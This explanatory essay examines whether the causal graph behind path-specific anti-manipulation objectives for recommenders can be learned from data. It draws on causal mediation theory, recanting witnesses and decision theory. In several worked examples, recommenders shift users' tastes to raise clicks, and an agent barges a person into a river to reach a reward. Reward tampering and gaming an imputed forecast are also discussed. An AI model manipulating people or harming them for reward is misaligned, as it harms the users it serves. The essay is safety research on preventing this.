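# Can the causal graph behind path-specific anti-manipulation objectives be learned from data?

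## What does a path-specific objective need from a causal graph?

A path-specific objective (PSO) is a training objective for an AI system that counts only the effects of an action on reward that travel along permitted causal paths. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, largely with manipulation in mind. A system that recommends articles and gets reward for clicks can do well by learning what its users like, or by changing them until their tastes are easy to predict. Farquhar and colleagues wanted an objective that doesn't reward the system for changing its users, so that training gives it no incentive to do so.

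Computing a path-specific objective requires a causal graph in which the user's preferences are a separate variable, with arrows running into and out of it. The designer isn't given this graph, and can observe clicks and viewing times but not preferences. If a user clicks differently after a month of recommendations, their preferences may have changed, or only their beliefs about what is available. Whether data could determine the graph's structure depends on exactly what the objective requires of it, which takes some formal definitions to state.

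### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows between them, with no loops. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the stock example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set the alarm off, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls. Burglar and earthquake are the alarm's *parents*, and the call is its *descendant*. The arrows show what an intervention would affect. If someone trips the alarm by hand, the company may call, but this has no effect on whether there is a burglar. To calculate with the graph, a modeller adds a rule for each variable that gives its value, or the probability of each value, from its parents. In a structural causal model, the rules are exact functions, and all the randomness comes from separate background variables that represent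 whatever the model leaves out.

Observed frequencies alone do not determine the arrows in a causal graph. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler and green grass. The same joint frequencies fit a model in which the sprinkler affects the grass and a model in which the grass affects the sprinkler, but the two models predict different results when someone turns the sprinkler on.

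The simplest intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the rule for *X* with a constant. This is a *hard* intervention, since it cuts *X* off from its usual causes. A *soft* intervention swaps in a different rule that may still depend on those causes. Pressing the alarm's test button is a hard intervention, while turning down its sensitivity is a soft one, because a burglar can still set it off, only less often. A hard intervention on a person's taste would fix what they like regardless of what they had watched, while a soft one would make their taste more or less impressionable.

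Models with exact rules also support more unusual questions. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, a choice that affects test results both directly and through attendance. One can ask how the students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. The model can be used to answer this even if that combination never occurs in an actual class, and the answer isolates the part of the effect that runs through attendance. A path-specific objective relies on a question of this form.

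### Reading an incentive off the graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions, some its utilities, and the rest other variables. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) includes one for a recommender, where the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. The user's original opinions and the system's model of them are upstream of the decision.

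The system has what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* if it would gain by using its decision to steer those opinions. Let *U* be total utility, *X* the variable in question and *d* some decision. Let *U*(*X*(*d*)) be the utility that would result if *X* took the value it would have had under *d*, while everything else followed the decision the agent actually makes. The incentive is present if, for every optimal policy, the expected value of *U*(*X*(*d*)) differs from the expected value of *U*, given what the agent has observed. In a later plain-language account, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same condition by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one acting only through *X* and the other acting on everything else. The incentive is present if the copy confined to *X* makes a difference to utility.

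The test on the graph is much simpler than the definition. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through *X*. *Agent Incentives* proves both directions. If there is no such path, the incentive cannot arise, whatever the model's parameters. If there is one, the incentive arises for some choice of parameters. In the recommender's diagram, the influenced opinions lie on such a path. The original opinions do not, because no post can change them, even if doing so would be useful. The incentive might lead the system to show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

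Recommenders that shift users' tastes already exist, and *ProRL* (2026) describes one designed to do so. Given a target item the user has never engaged with, the recommender picks a sequence of intermediate items, each of which the user is likely to accept, to move the user's preferences toward the target.

This incentive analysis starts from a causal graph that somebody has already drawn, which is why *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes it as descriptive. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues concede that one must know the causal relationships, but add that this is easier than it sounds because many of them follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. That is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, which an engineer specified, but not of the arrows within the user's mind, which are the ones a PSO against manipulation has to cut.

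### Delicate state and the objective

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into two parts. *Delicate* state, written *Z*, is both *subtle*, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. The rest is *robust* state, written *S*, for which the designer can specify a reward in the usual way. For example, a media platform might know exactly how much to penalize the bandwidth its recommendations use, but have no idea what reward to assign to a change in someone's politics.

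*Z* can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of a person's possible political views, or it may be wrong for a company to impose one. The law may forbid a reward that would be easy to write, as when *Z* is the market price of an asset. The reward may also be impossible to enforce when *Z* is the program that computes it, because an agent that rewrites the program also escapes the penalty for doing so.

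Removing the incentive makes people safer only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to damage it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet.

The objective then works as follows. At each step the agent weighs a candidate action *a* against a default action *ā*, on the assumption that it will follow some policy π afterwards. It scores *a* by the return that would follow if it took *a* while the delicate state developed as it would have under *ā*:

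PSO(*a*) = *U*(π, *a*, *Z*(*ā*)) − *U*(π, *ā*)

In words, this is the return from the candidate action, with the delicate state set to what it would have been under the default, minus the return from the default itself. The subtracted term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. On the graph, the construction deletes every arrow into *Z* from the action or from anything the action affects. This leaves no path from action to reward through *Z*, so by the graphical test the agent has no incentive to influence *Z*. The arrows out of *Z* stay in place, so the agent still takes account of what the user likes. Setting *Z* is a hard intervention inside the model and does not fix the actual user's tastes.

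A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of an earlier version of the idea, contains an example small enough to compute. A recommender lines up five posts, and after each one the user either clicks through to the next or leaves. A cat post is clicked with probability 0.5. A panda post is clicked with probability 0.4, but a user who clicks on one changes their opinion of pandas and will click on every panda post after it. Five cat posts bring about 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on), while five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. If the user's opinion of pandas is instead held at its original value throughout, five panda posts bring only about 0.66 clicks (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on), and the system shows cats.

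That calculation froze the user's opinion where it stood, which is one of three ways Farquhar and colleagues suggest for filling in *Z*(*ā*).

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What the designer has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted default policy | Simulate the whole system under that policy |
| State baseline | What a chosen rule predicts from the previous state | Know how the state tends to develop naturally |
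| Fixed state | Its value at the moment of decision | Record that value, and expect it to change little |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the policy baseline as the principled choice and the other two as heuristics. For a recommender, the default policy might be to show articles at random. Under any of the three, the value used for *Z* must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is evaluating, or the incentive to manipulate returns. If *Z* is forecast from the agent's own behaviour, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. The fixed state needs no theory of how tastes develop, but it does need a preference node whose value someone can record. It also needs a model of how a user with exactly those preferences would respond to the fifth panda post, even though there may be no such user after four panda posts.

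### The barging example

In the paper's smallest demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river. Taking the long path gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Taking the short path does nothing while the person blocks it, but gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode once the person is in the river. The agent can also barge, which gives no reward and puts the person in the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser barges, then takes the short path and gets 10.

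If we treat the person's position as delicate state and use the fixed-state baseline, the agent values every plan as if the person stays on the path. The short path is then worth 0, no matter how much the agent barges first, so it takes the long path for 1. This is a poor result under the reward function as written, but it is the intended one, because that function leaves out the person's interest in staying dry. Farquhar and colleagues check this against a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging, on which the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

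The path-specific agent still responds to where the person is. In a second version, it makes a random move one time in ten, so it occasionally barges by accident. Its next decision starts from the new position, with the person already in the river, so it walks down the short path and takes the 10. This agent earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 on the corrected score. It exploits a change in the delicate state that it did not try to produce, which Farquhar and colleagues think is the right behaviour in many cases.

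The demonstration depends on a correct graph. Suppose the designer had added a separate variable for whether the path is clear, classified it as robust state, and drawn it as a direct effect of the agent's move, overlooking that it also depends on where the person stands. Setting the person's position to "on the path" would then leave the path clear after a barge, and barging followed by the short path would again be worth 10. The agent would push the person in, even though the formula had not changed. This mistake is unlikely in the riverbank example, but it is easy to make and hard to notice when the variables are preferences, moods, habits and beliefs.

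### Side effects and earlier versions

Even with the right graph, removing the incentive does not stop the influence, because posts still change opinions in the world after the designer deletes arrows from the model. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore distinguishes instrumental control incentives from *impact incentives*, which cover an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's utility or is a side effect.

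Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise a system for moving the user's preferences away from some baseline. Such a penalty creates an incentive to stop the user from picking up new interests. A path-specific objective creates no incentive either to change the user's preferences or to keep them fixed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does nothing about echo chambers and filter bubbles that form unintentionally.

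Armstrong and Gorman think the problem goes beyond side effects. They argue that when the delicate variable is statistically related to whatever earns the system its reward, the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and give the example of a user whose most interesting content is also the content that would radicalise them. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences, but they call it contingent and a matter of degree, and they cannot prove it. The assumption fails in their own recommender simulation, where even random recommendations shift users' tastes.

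Several older proposals share this structure. The frozen preference model in *Agent Incentives* is a fixed-state baseline, in which designers train a model of what the user likes, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks that model predicts. Counterfactual reward functions, designed to stop agents from tampering with their own reward, are a policy baseline in which the reward function is the delicate state. The general idea goes back at least to Taylor (2016). In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor credits it to Chris Olah and warns that defining the channel precisely would be difficult in any practical application.

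### Four questions inside "learnable"

Farquhar and colleagues repeat that warning in more detail, listing graph discovery among the unsolved problems. A designer has to define the variables as well as the arrows, and it is unclear how to divide reality into variables. They add that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what counts as delicate is ethically complicated. Ward and colleagues start with a causal model that already contains the user's preferences.

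Whether such a graph can be learned is really four questions, and answering one may not settle the others. The panda posts are enough to show how they differ.

A path-specific objective needs a graph with a node for the user's preference, but a recommender's log of posts shown and clicks received cannot establish that such a variable exists. A graph that runs from posts to an interest in pandas to clicks will fit the log, and so will a graph with only arrows from earlier posts to later clicks. As noted in another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post, one can always replace a path through a node with a single arrow and keep the same predictions. The objective cannot be defined on the shorter graph, because that graph has no preference node to hold at its default. In a discussion below Hammond and colleagues' introduction, one participant suggests that causal relations are objective once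 every variable has an agreed procedure for measuring it and another for setting it. A sprinkler has both, but it is much less clear what setting a preference would involve. Letting a language model draw the graph, as the agent in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) does from its task description, does not help much either. The agent revises its draft as it acts, but an interaction log that fits both graphs gives it no reason to prefer the one with the preference node.

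The graph must show which arrows enter the variables that represent a user's interests. Suppose a user opens a post about pandas and is interested in pandas. The post may have created the interest, or a documentary may have created it that same week and the interest led the user to open the post. If the system assigns posts at random, it can distinguish these two explanations, provided that someone can measure the interest.

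A path-specific objective requires the size of the effect along each path separately. For example, some of the rise in the click rate from 0.4 to 1 may come from a change in taste and some from a habit of clicking. A quantity is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, a large enough sample of a stated kind of data would determine it uniquely. Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments alone do not identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step.

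A path-specific objective also requires identifying which variable is the user's preference. Suppose some method recovers from the click log a hidden quantity that jumps when the user opens a panda post and raises the click rate afterwards. This could be a new fondness for pandas, or it could be a user who already liked pandas discovering that this site's panda posts are good. The log would be the same in both cases. A designer who objects to changing what people want, but not to informing them, would hold the quantity fixed if it is a fondness and let it vary if it is a discovery. The system shows cats if the quantity is held fixed, because the panda sequence is then worth only 0.66 clicks, and pandas if it can vary, because the sequence is then worth 2.

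## If the graph were known, could the permitted effect be measured?

Suppose a designer knows the correct causal graph, including a node for the user's taste, and can measure taste and even set it by experiment. To train on a path-specific objective, the designer still needs to know how many clicks an action would bring if taste developed as it would have under the default. Statisticians had studied such quantities for years before anyone wanted one for a recommender, mostly to understand drugs and their side effects.

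### Path-specific effects as nested counterfactuals

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Pearl's *controlled* direct effect is the effect of the drug when every patient takes a prescribed dose of aspirin. An experiment can measure this by assigning both the drug and the aspirin. The *natural* direct effect is the effect of the drug when each patient takes as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without the drug. A manufacturer would want to know the natural direct effect before reformulating the drug so that it no longer causes headaches.

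The natural direct effect can be zero even when the controlled direct effect is not. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug might work for them only with aspirin. Their natural direct effect is zero because they would take no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero, since the drug works for them at that dose.

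*Y*(*a*, *z*) is the outcome under action *a* when the intermediate variable is set to *z*, and *Z*(*ā*) is, as before, that variable's value under the default action. The natural direct effect is the average of *Y*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) − *Y*(*ā*). Its first term is a *nested counterfactual*, an outcome under one action with a variable set to the value it would have had under another. When *Y* is clicks and *Z* is taste, a PSO maximises this term.

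In larger graphs, a variable may have to change along one path but stay fixed along another, so holding whole variables fixed no longer works. Pearl's general definition instead sets the inputs to each variable's rule. The rule receives a parent's new value if the arrow from that parent is permitted, and otherwise receives the value the parent would have had under the default. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the action in this modified model.

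Measuring it is awkward because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Pearl found a way round this for the simplest graphs. If *Y*(*a*, *z*) is statistically independent of *Z*(*ā*), perhaps after adjusting for background characteristics, then

average of *Y*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) = Σ over *z* of [average of *Y*(*a*, *z*)] × P(*Z*(*ā*) = *z*)

and two separate experiments supply the two factors. Say that 30% of users come to like pandas under the default feed. In a second experiment, which sets both post and taste, panda posts get a click from 90% of panda lovers and 20% of everyone else. The answer is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 clicks per post.

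### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments are enough to measure a path-specific effect. They assume that the investigator can run every possible experiment on the variables in the graph, with unlimited samples, and that no hidden common causes link those variables. Even so, the effect is unidentifiable if and only if, for some variable other than the action, a permitted path leads to it from the action and both a permitted path and a blocked path lead from it to the outcome. They call such a variable a *recanting witness*, because it has to take the value it would have with the action along one path and the value it would have without the action along the other.

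Their example is the AIDS drug AZT. In their model, it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. An investigator who suspects that AZT and antibiotics interact badly might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. No experiment on these variables can answer this. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it would need to take the value it has with AZT on the direct path and the value it has without AZT on the path through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

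Farquhar and colleagues reverse a negation when they restate the theorem, so that in their version a witness makes the effect identifiable, but they apply the theorem correctly. In their graph the witness is *S*₁, the robust state after the first action. It affects later rewards directly, which the objective permits, and the later delicate state, which the objective blocks. For a recommender, *S*₁ might be what the user has just watched, which changes both what they will click on next and their taste.

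This problem does not arise with a single time step, because *S*₁ has had no time to affect taste and the only arrow to cut comes directly from the action. With more steps it is hard to avoid. Even if watching a video did not affect taste, a recommender normally picks its second post based on how the first one did. The second post is then itself a witness, because it gets clicks directly and also shapes the taste behind later clicks.

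Tailoring actions to individuals also makes the permitted effect harder to identify. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) studies treatment policies that maximise one part of an effect, such as the chemical action of an HIV drug with patients' adherence held at a reference level. Path-specific effects are identifiable in strictly fewer cases for policies that respond to a patient's characteristics than for fixed treatment assignments. The same difficulty applies to recommenders, which respond to the characteristics of each user.

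### An illustration with a coin

A toy example shows what the experiments miss. A recommender can take a default action *ā* or a candidate action *a*. The action *A* influences which topic *W* the user watches, cats or pandas. The user comes to like whichever topic they watch, so their taste *Z* always equals *W*. The user then clicks (*Y* = 1) exactly when *W* and *Z* are equal. The permitted path is *A* → *W* → *Y* and the blocked path is *A* → *W* → *Z* → *Y*, which makes *W* a recanting witness. Under either action, half the users watch cats and half watch pandas.

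The PSO scores *a* by whether users would click if they watched what *a* leads them to watch but had the taste that *ā* would have given them. Leaving out the default's own return, the score is the probability that *W*(*a*) = *W*(*ā*). It is 1 if the choice of action changes nobody's topic, and 0 if it switches everybody's, so that users who would watch cats under *ā* watch pandas under *a* and vice versa.

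Every experiment gives the same data in both cases. If the designer assigns either action, half the users watch each topic and all of them click. If the designer sets the topic, users' tastes come to match it and everyone clicks. If the designer sets only the taste, half of them click, and if the designer sets both, only those whose taste matches the topic click. This list of experiments is generous, since it includes setting people's tastes directly. From logs alone, the designer couldn't learn that a mismatched user doesn't click, because taste always matches topic there.

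The difference affects which action the system chooses. A third action that earned 0.6 clicks per user, whatever they watched, would be worse than *a* in the first population but better in the second.

The problem also arises when the action has a visible effect. In the counterexample behind their theorem, Avin and colleagues use a variable that equals 1 for two-thirds of cases under one action and for one-third under the other. Either every case switched, two-thirds from 1 to 0 and one-third from 0 to 1, or only one-third switched, all from 1 to 0. The experimental results fit both possibilities. If that variable were the topic in the toy example, the PSO would give 0 under the first possibility and 2/3 under the second.

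### Assumptions about two worlds at once

The missing information is how *W*(*a*) and *W*(*ā*) are related within one person. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a trial that would reveal this, an idea they credit to Robins and Greenland. Researchers would observe a person under the first condition, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person under the second. This is rarely possible in medicine. It is even harder for tastes, because the lasting change under study would spoil the second observation. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) treats the obstacle more generally by examining which counterfactual distributions physical operations can sample. Sampling becomes difficult when a quantity requires a second version of the same variable in the same unit.

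A designer can assume what the trial would have shown. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) gives two assumptions that identify the effect despite a witness. One is that the witness's values under the two actions are independent, like separate coin tosses. The other is that one value is a fixed function of the other, as happens if an action moves people up or down a continuous scale without changing their order (*rank preservation*). The two assumptions lead to different formulas and so to different answers. Neither restricts what the data can look like, so Robins and Richardson see "no empirical basis" for choosing between them and advise against adopting either just to get a number.

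For a two-valued topic, the nearest thing to rank preservation is to assume that all users who switch do so in the same direction. Here is what each assumption implies for the toy example, with three different effects of the action on the share of users watching pandas:

| Assumption about one user's topic under the two actions | 50% under *ā*, 50% under *a* | 67% under *ā*, 33% under *a* | 95% under *ā*, 90% under *a* |
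|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| All who switch do so in the same direction | 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The first row gives bounds, the full range of values compatible with the experiments. If the shares are *p* and *q*, the score lies between |*p* + *q* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *q*|. These bounds are useful when nearly everyone does the same thing under both actions, as in the last column, but they don't help with the coin. If the bounds for one action lie entirely above those for another, the designer can rank the two without any assumption about the witness. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) looks for the experiments that would tighten such bounds the most. One of its candidates is a joint probability of outcomes under two different treatments, which it labels an assumption because no trial can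 measure it. Setting that probability to zero assumes that the treatment harms nobody, which is a one-direction assumption like the one in the table's last row.

Linear models are also an exception to the theorem. Andrews and Didelez show that in a linear model the action shifts the witness by the same amount in every person, so the witness's value under one action determines its value under the other. A designer who relied on this exception would have to assume that a post about pandas raises every user's interest in pandas by the same amount.

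Single-step tasks also need an untestable assumption, though a weaker one. Pearl's formula requires *Y*(*a*, *z*) to be independent of *Z*(*ā*), and these belong to two incompatible worlds, one with the action and one without it. Andrews and Didelez use a hypothetical gene to show how this *cross-world independence* can fail. The gene slows walking in people who have not had a knee replacement. In people who have had one, it no longer affects the joint but causes scarring, which lowers their quality of life. Nothing confounds walking speed and quality of life within either group, so no ordinary check reveals a problem. But the people who would walk slowly without surgery are the same people who would scar badly with it, so the formula gives the wrong direct effect.

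They then simulated this situation under 327,680 combinations of plausible parameters. For a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the formula was never off by more than about 0.04, but even an error that small could be large relative to the effect. In the worst case, the true effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, an error of nearly 70%. The bounds that avoid the assumption ran from −0.424 to 0.566, so they did not even show whether the effect was positive or negative.

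Critics object that nothing could expose such an error. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the cross-world model gets the direct effect wrong even though it correctly predicts every experiment on the graph's variables. On a strict Popperian view, a theory is not scientific if no experiment can refute its claims. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the field as roughly divided between sceptics and advocates of cross-world assumptions, and notes that treatment-induced confounding, the situation with a witness, typically prevents identification even if these assumptions hold. Robins and Richardson themselves think the critics distinguish too sharply between claims that experiments can refute and claims they can't, since many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or infeasible, and interpreting the rest also requires untestable assumptions.

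*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reports that Pearl defended the quantity with an example in which it becomes testable. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the cigarette causes them only in ways that don't involve blood pressure. The effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is then the effect of a nicotine-free cigarette, and once such a cigarette exists, a trial can check the prediction. The paper develops this into a general theory, without nested counterfactuals, in which future randomised trials can test claims about mediation. The theory agrees closely with Pearl's except where there is a recanting witness, which is unfortunately the case that matters for a multi-step recommender. Even for a single step, the designer would need the equivalent of a nicotine-free cigarette: a post that draws the same clicks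 from people of a given taste but cannot change that taste.

Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, consider a hypothetical marker that would serve the same purpose without splitting the treatment. The marker would be present before the treatment, be unaffected by it, and determine what the intermediate variable would be under a reference condition. In a vaccine trial, it would identify the people who would catch the infection if unvaccinated. For a recommender, it would be a trait, known before the session, that determines which taste a user would have developed under the default feed. Observing such a marker would make parts of the assumption testable, but Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers are plausible in most settings.

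### Simulators and substitute quantities

Farquhar and colleagues propose to compute the objective in simulation, where these problems don't arise. A simulator contains every rule and every random draw, so a programmer can run the same simulated user twice, once under each action. If the designer also built the real environment, as with a game or reward code, they can copy its rules into the simulator.

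A simulator of human users has to be built from data, and the data don't determine the rule that the score depends on. Accurate predictions are therefore no reason to trust the simulator's version of that rule. In the toy example, one programmer might set the topic equal to the coin toss, and another might do the same but reverse the toss whenever the action is *a*. Both programs match every log and every experiment, but one gives a score of 1 and the other 0. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem for simulated physical tasks, where two models can agree on every visible trajectory but disagree about which hidden friction or contact produced it, and therefore about what another action would have done in that episode.

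Another option is to measure a different quantity. Nabi and Benkeser review *interventional* effects, which replace the person's own *Z*(*ā*) with a random draw from the distribution of *Z* under the default. Identifying these effects requires no cross-world assumption. In the coin example, the interventional score is 0.5 for both populations. Nabi and Benkeser object that such an effect need not describe how the treatment actually works. That is a serious problem for an epidemiologist, but less serious for a designer who only needs a training signal.

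Farquhar and colleagues' method is arguably already of this kind. Their definition uses the same user's counterfactual taste, *Z*(*ā*), but their policy baseline samples a value from the distribution that taste would follow under the default policy, given the current state. The sample is not that user's *Z*(*ā*), though the more the current state reveals about the user, the closer the two will be.

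### Removing the incentive with a wrong estimate

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their estimates of *Z* will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that removing the incentive doesn't require accuracy. Any imputed value that does not depend on the action removes the incentive by cutting the path through taste in the training model. The designer of the coin example could use each user's correct default taste, toss a fresh coin, or write down "pandas" for everyone, and the agent would still gain nothing by changing what people like.

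This is correct, but a bad estimate can make both the recommendations and their side effects much worse, even though it does not bring the incentive back. Suppose the designer writes down "pandas" for everyone. The training model then gives a reward whenever a user watches pandas, so if some action gets all users to watch pandas, the agent will take it and score a perfect 1. Taste copies topic, so every user ends up liking pandas, including the half who would have liked cats under the default. The agent changes the tastes of that half without having any incentive to do so. With the correct values imputed, its best policy would be to lead each user to whatever they would have liked under the default, which would leave everyone's taste the same as under the default.

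In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, the choice of estimate made little difference. The fixed-state, state and policy baselines all slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead, and none reduced accuracy much. But preferences changed very little at each step, which probably kept the three estimates close together. The program also had direct access to every user's preferences.

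The requirement that the imputed value not depend on the action also covers the system's earlier actions. If a designer refits the forecast of default tastes every month, using data from the same users the recommender has been steering, the forecast depends on those earlier actions. A system trained over several months could then gain by shifting the forecast.

The guarantee also covers only what the designer has put into *Z*. Suppose *Z* consists of users' answers to a monthly survey, while their clicks depend on tastes that the survey only partly captures. Fixing the survey answers leaves the path from posts through tastes to clicks open, so the agent still gains by changing tastes. The designer's diagram would not show this incentive, because it doesn't include tastes. Farquhar and colleagues note that when part of the delicate state is unobserved, the objective has to block the paths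 through that part as well. They add that the agent can't compute such an objective, but a designer who knows the unobserved part can. That works for simulated users, whose tastes are numbers in a program, but the designer of a real recommender can't observe users' tastes any better than the agent can.

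## Can choices show whether values or beliefs changed?

A designer who can't observe users' tastes could try to infer them from what users choose. Decision theorists have worked for decades on a closely related task, inferring what people believe from the bets they accept. They found that bets reveal a person's beliefs only if we already know how much that person values a prize in each possible situation. A designer faces the same problem when trying to tell from choices whether a post changed a user's values or only their beliefs.

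### How a bet measures a belief

In expected utility theory, a person faces several possible *states* of the world and chooses among *acts*, each of which has an outcome in every state. Buying flood insurance is an act: it costs the premium whether or not the river rises, and pays out only if it does. The person attaches a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. With two states, an act that yields *x*₁ in state 1 and *x*₂ in state 2 has the value

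*p*₁ × *u*₁(*x*₁) + *p*₂ × *u*₂(*x*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the person's probabilities. There are two utility functions because the same outcome may be worth more in one state than in the other, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from choices. If a person's choices satisfy a few postulates, then some set of probabilities and some utility function, the same in every state, will reproduce all of them. A simple way to measure a single probability on this theory is to let someone choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if a coin lands heads. If they don't mind which, their probability of rain is one half, and if they prefer the bet on rain, it is higher.

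Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, illustrates two assumptions of this procedure with an archer about to compete at the Olympics. The first is that the probability of a state doesn't depend on the prize attached to it. The archer is indifferent between receiving $100 if he wins, if he loses or if a coin lands heads. He might not be indifferent if the prize were $100,000, because that much money for losing might tempt him to miss on purpose. The second assumption is that the utility of a prize doesn't depend on the state. But winning might turn the archer from a contented gym teacher into a rich maker of sports equipment who no longer minds taking risks with money.

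If utility does depend on the state, a change in the probabilities can cancel a change in the utilities, because the value of an act depends only on their product in each state. We can replace the probabilities with any other positive *q*₁ and *q*₂ that add up to 1, and multiply the utility in each state by *p*/*q* for that state. Since *q* × (*p*/*q*) × *u* = *p* × *u*, every act keeps its value and the person makes the same choices. Even a complete record of someone's preferences among acts would therefore not reveal their probabilities, as Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy*.

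Such a record can show that a person gives an event a probability above zero, because otherwise they would not care what they receive in it, as Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. It cannot show anything firmer about their beliefs, not even which of two events they consider more likely.

### A letter about Mr Smith

Theorists knew about this difficulty early. Frank Ramsey, a pioneer of the betting approach, called events in which the bettor has no stake of their own "ethically neutral". Drèze developed the basic ideas of his treatment in the late 1950s and discussed them with Savage.

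A later example made the problem famous. Aumann (1987) raised the problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, using the case of a Mr Smith whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's retelling, Mr Smith is a surgeon and his wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

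Suppose Mr Smith thinks success and failure equally likely, and that if his wife died he would enjoy any sum of money half as much. A bet that pays a dollar if the operation succeeds is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and one that pays a dollar if it fails is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He bets as if success were twice as likely as failure, so Savage's method assigns success a probability of 2/3. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the decision theorist cannot detect the error from them.

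Baccelli also considers reactions that would show up in the bets. Suppose bereavement would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that *x* dollars would be worth only √*x* to him. He can bet on the operation failing, to which he gives a probability of 0.5, or on an event with a probability of 0.1 that can occur only if it succeeds. With $100 at stake, he prefers the bet on the rarer event (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × √100 = 5). With $9 at stake, he prefers the bet on failure (0.5 × √9 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). No ranking of the two events by likelihood fits both choices, which violates one of the postulates. But if nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he would pay nothing for a bet on failure. His choices would again satisfy the postulates, and Savage's method would give failure a probability of zero.

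Savage conceded that the problem was serious but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", in a reply that Tsakas quotes. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derived probabilities and utilities jointly without assuming any relation between a person's preferences in different states. Baccelli argues that any complete solution of this sort needs preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as rankings of hypothetical situations. Drèze studied people who can influence the events they bet on, as the archer can, but Baccelli (2019) concludes that this approach is not enough in general.

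### Why one utility function gives one belief

Assuming that utility is the same in every state removes the ambiguity. Suppose a dollar is worth the same to Mr Smith whether or not his wife survives, but when he bets, he values a dollar after success twice as much as a dollar after failure. Only his probabilities can account for the difference, so they must be 2/3 for success and 1/3 for failure.

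Choices can support only part of this assumption. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) separates it into two claims. The first, that some state-independent utility function reproduces the person's choices, can be tested with those choices. The second, that this function is the person's actual utility, needs additional data. Mr Smith's choices, with his enjoyment halved, pass the test of the first claim, but the utility function it finds is not his actual one.

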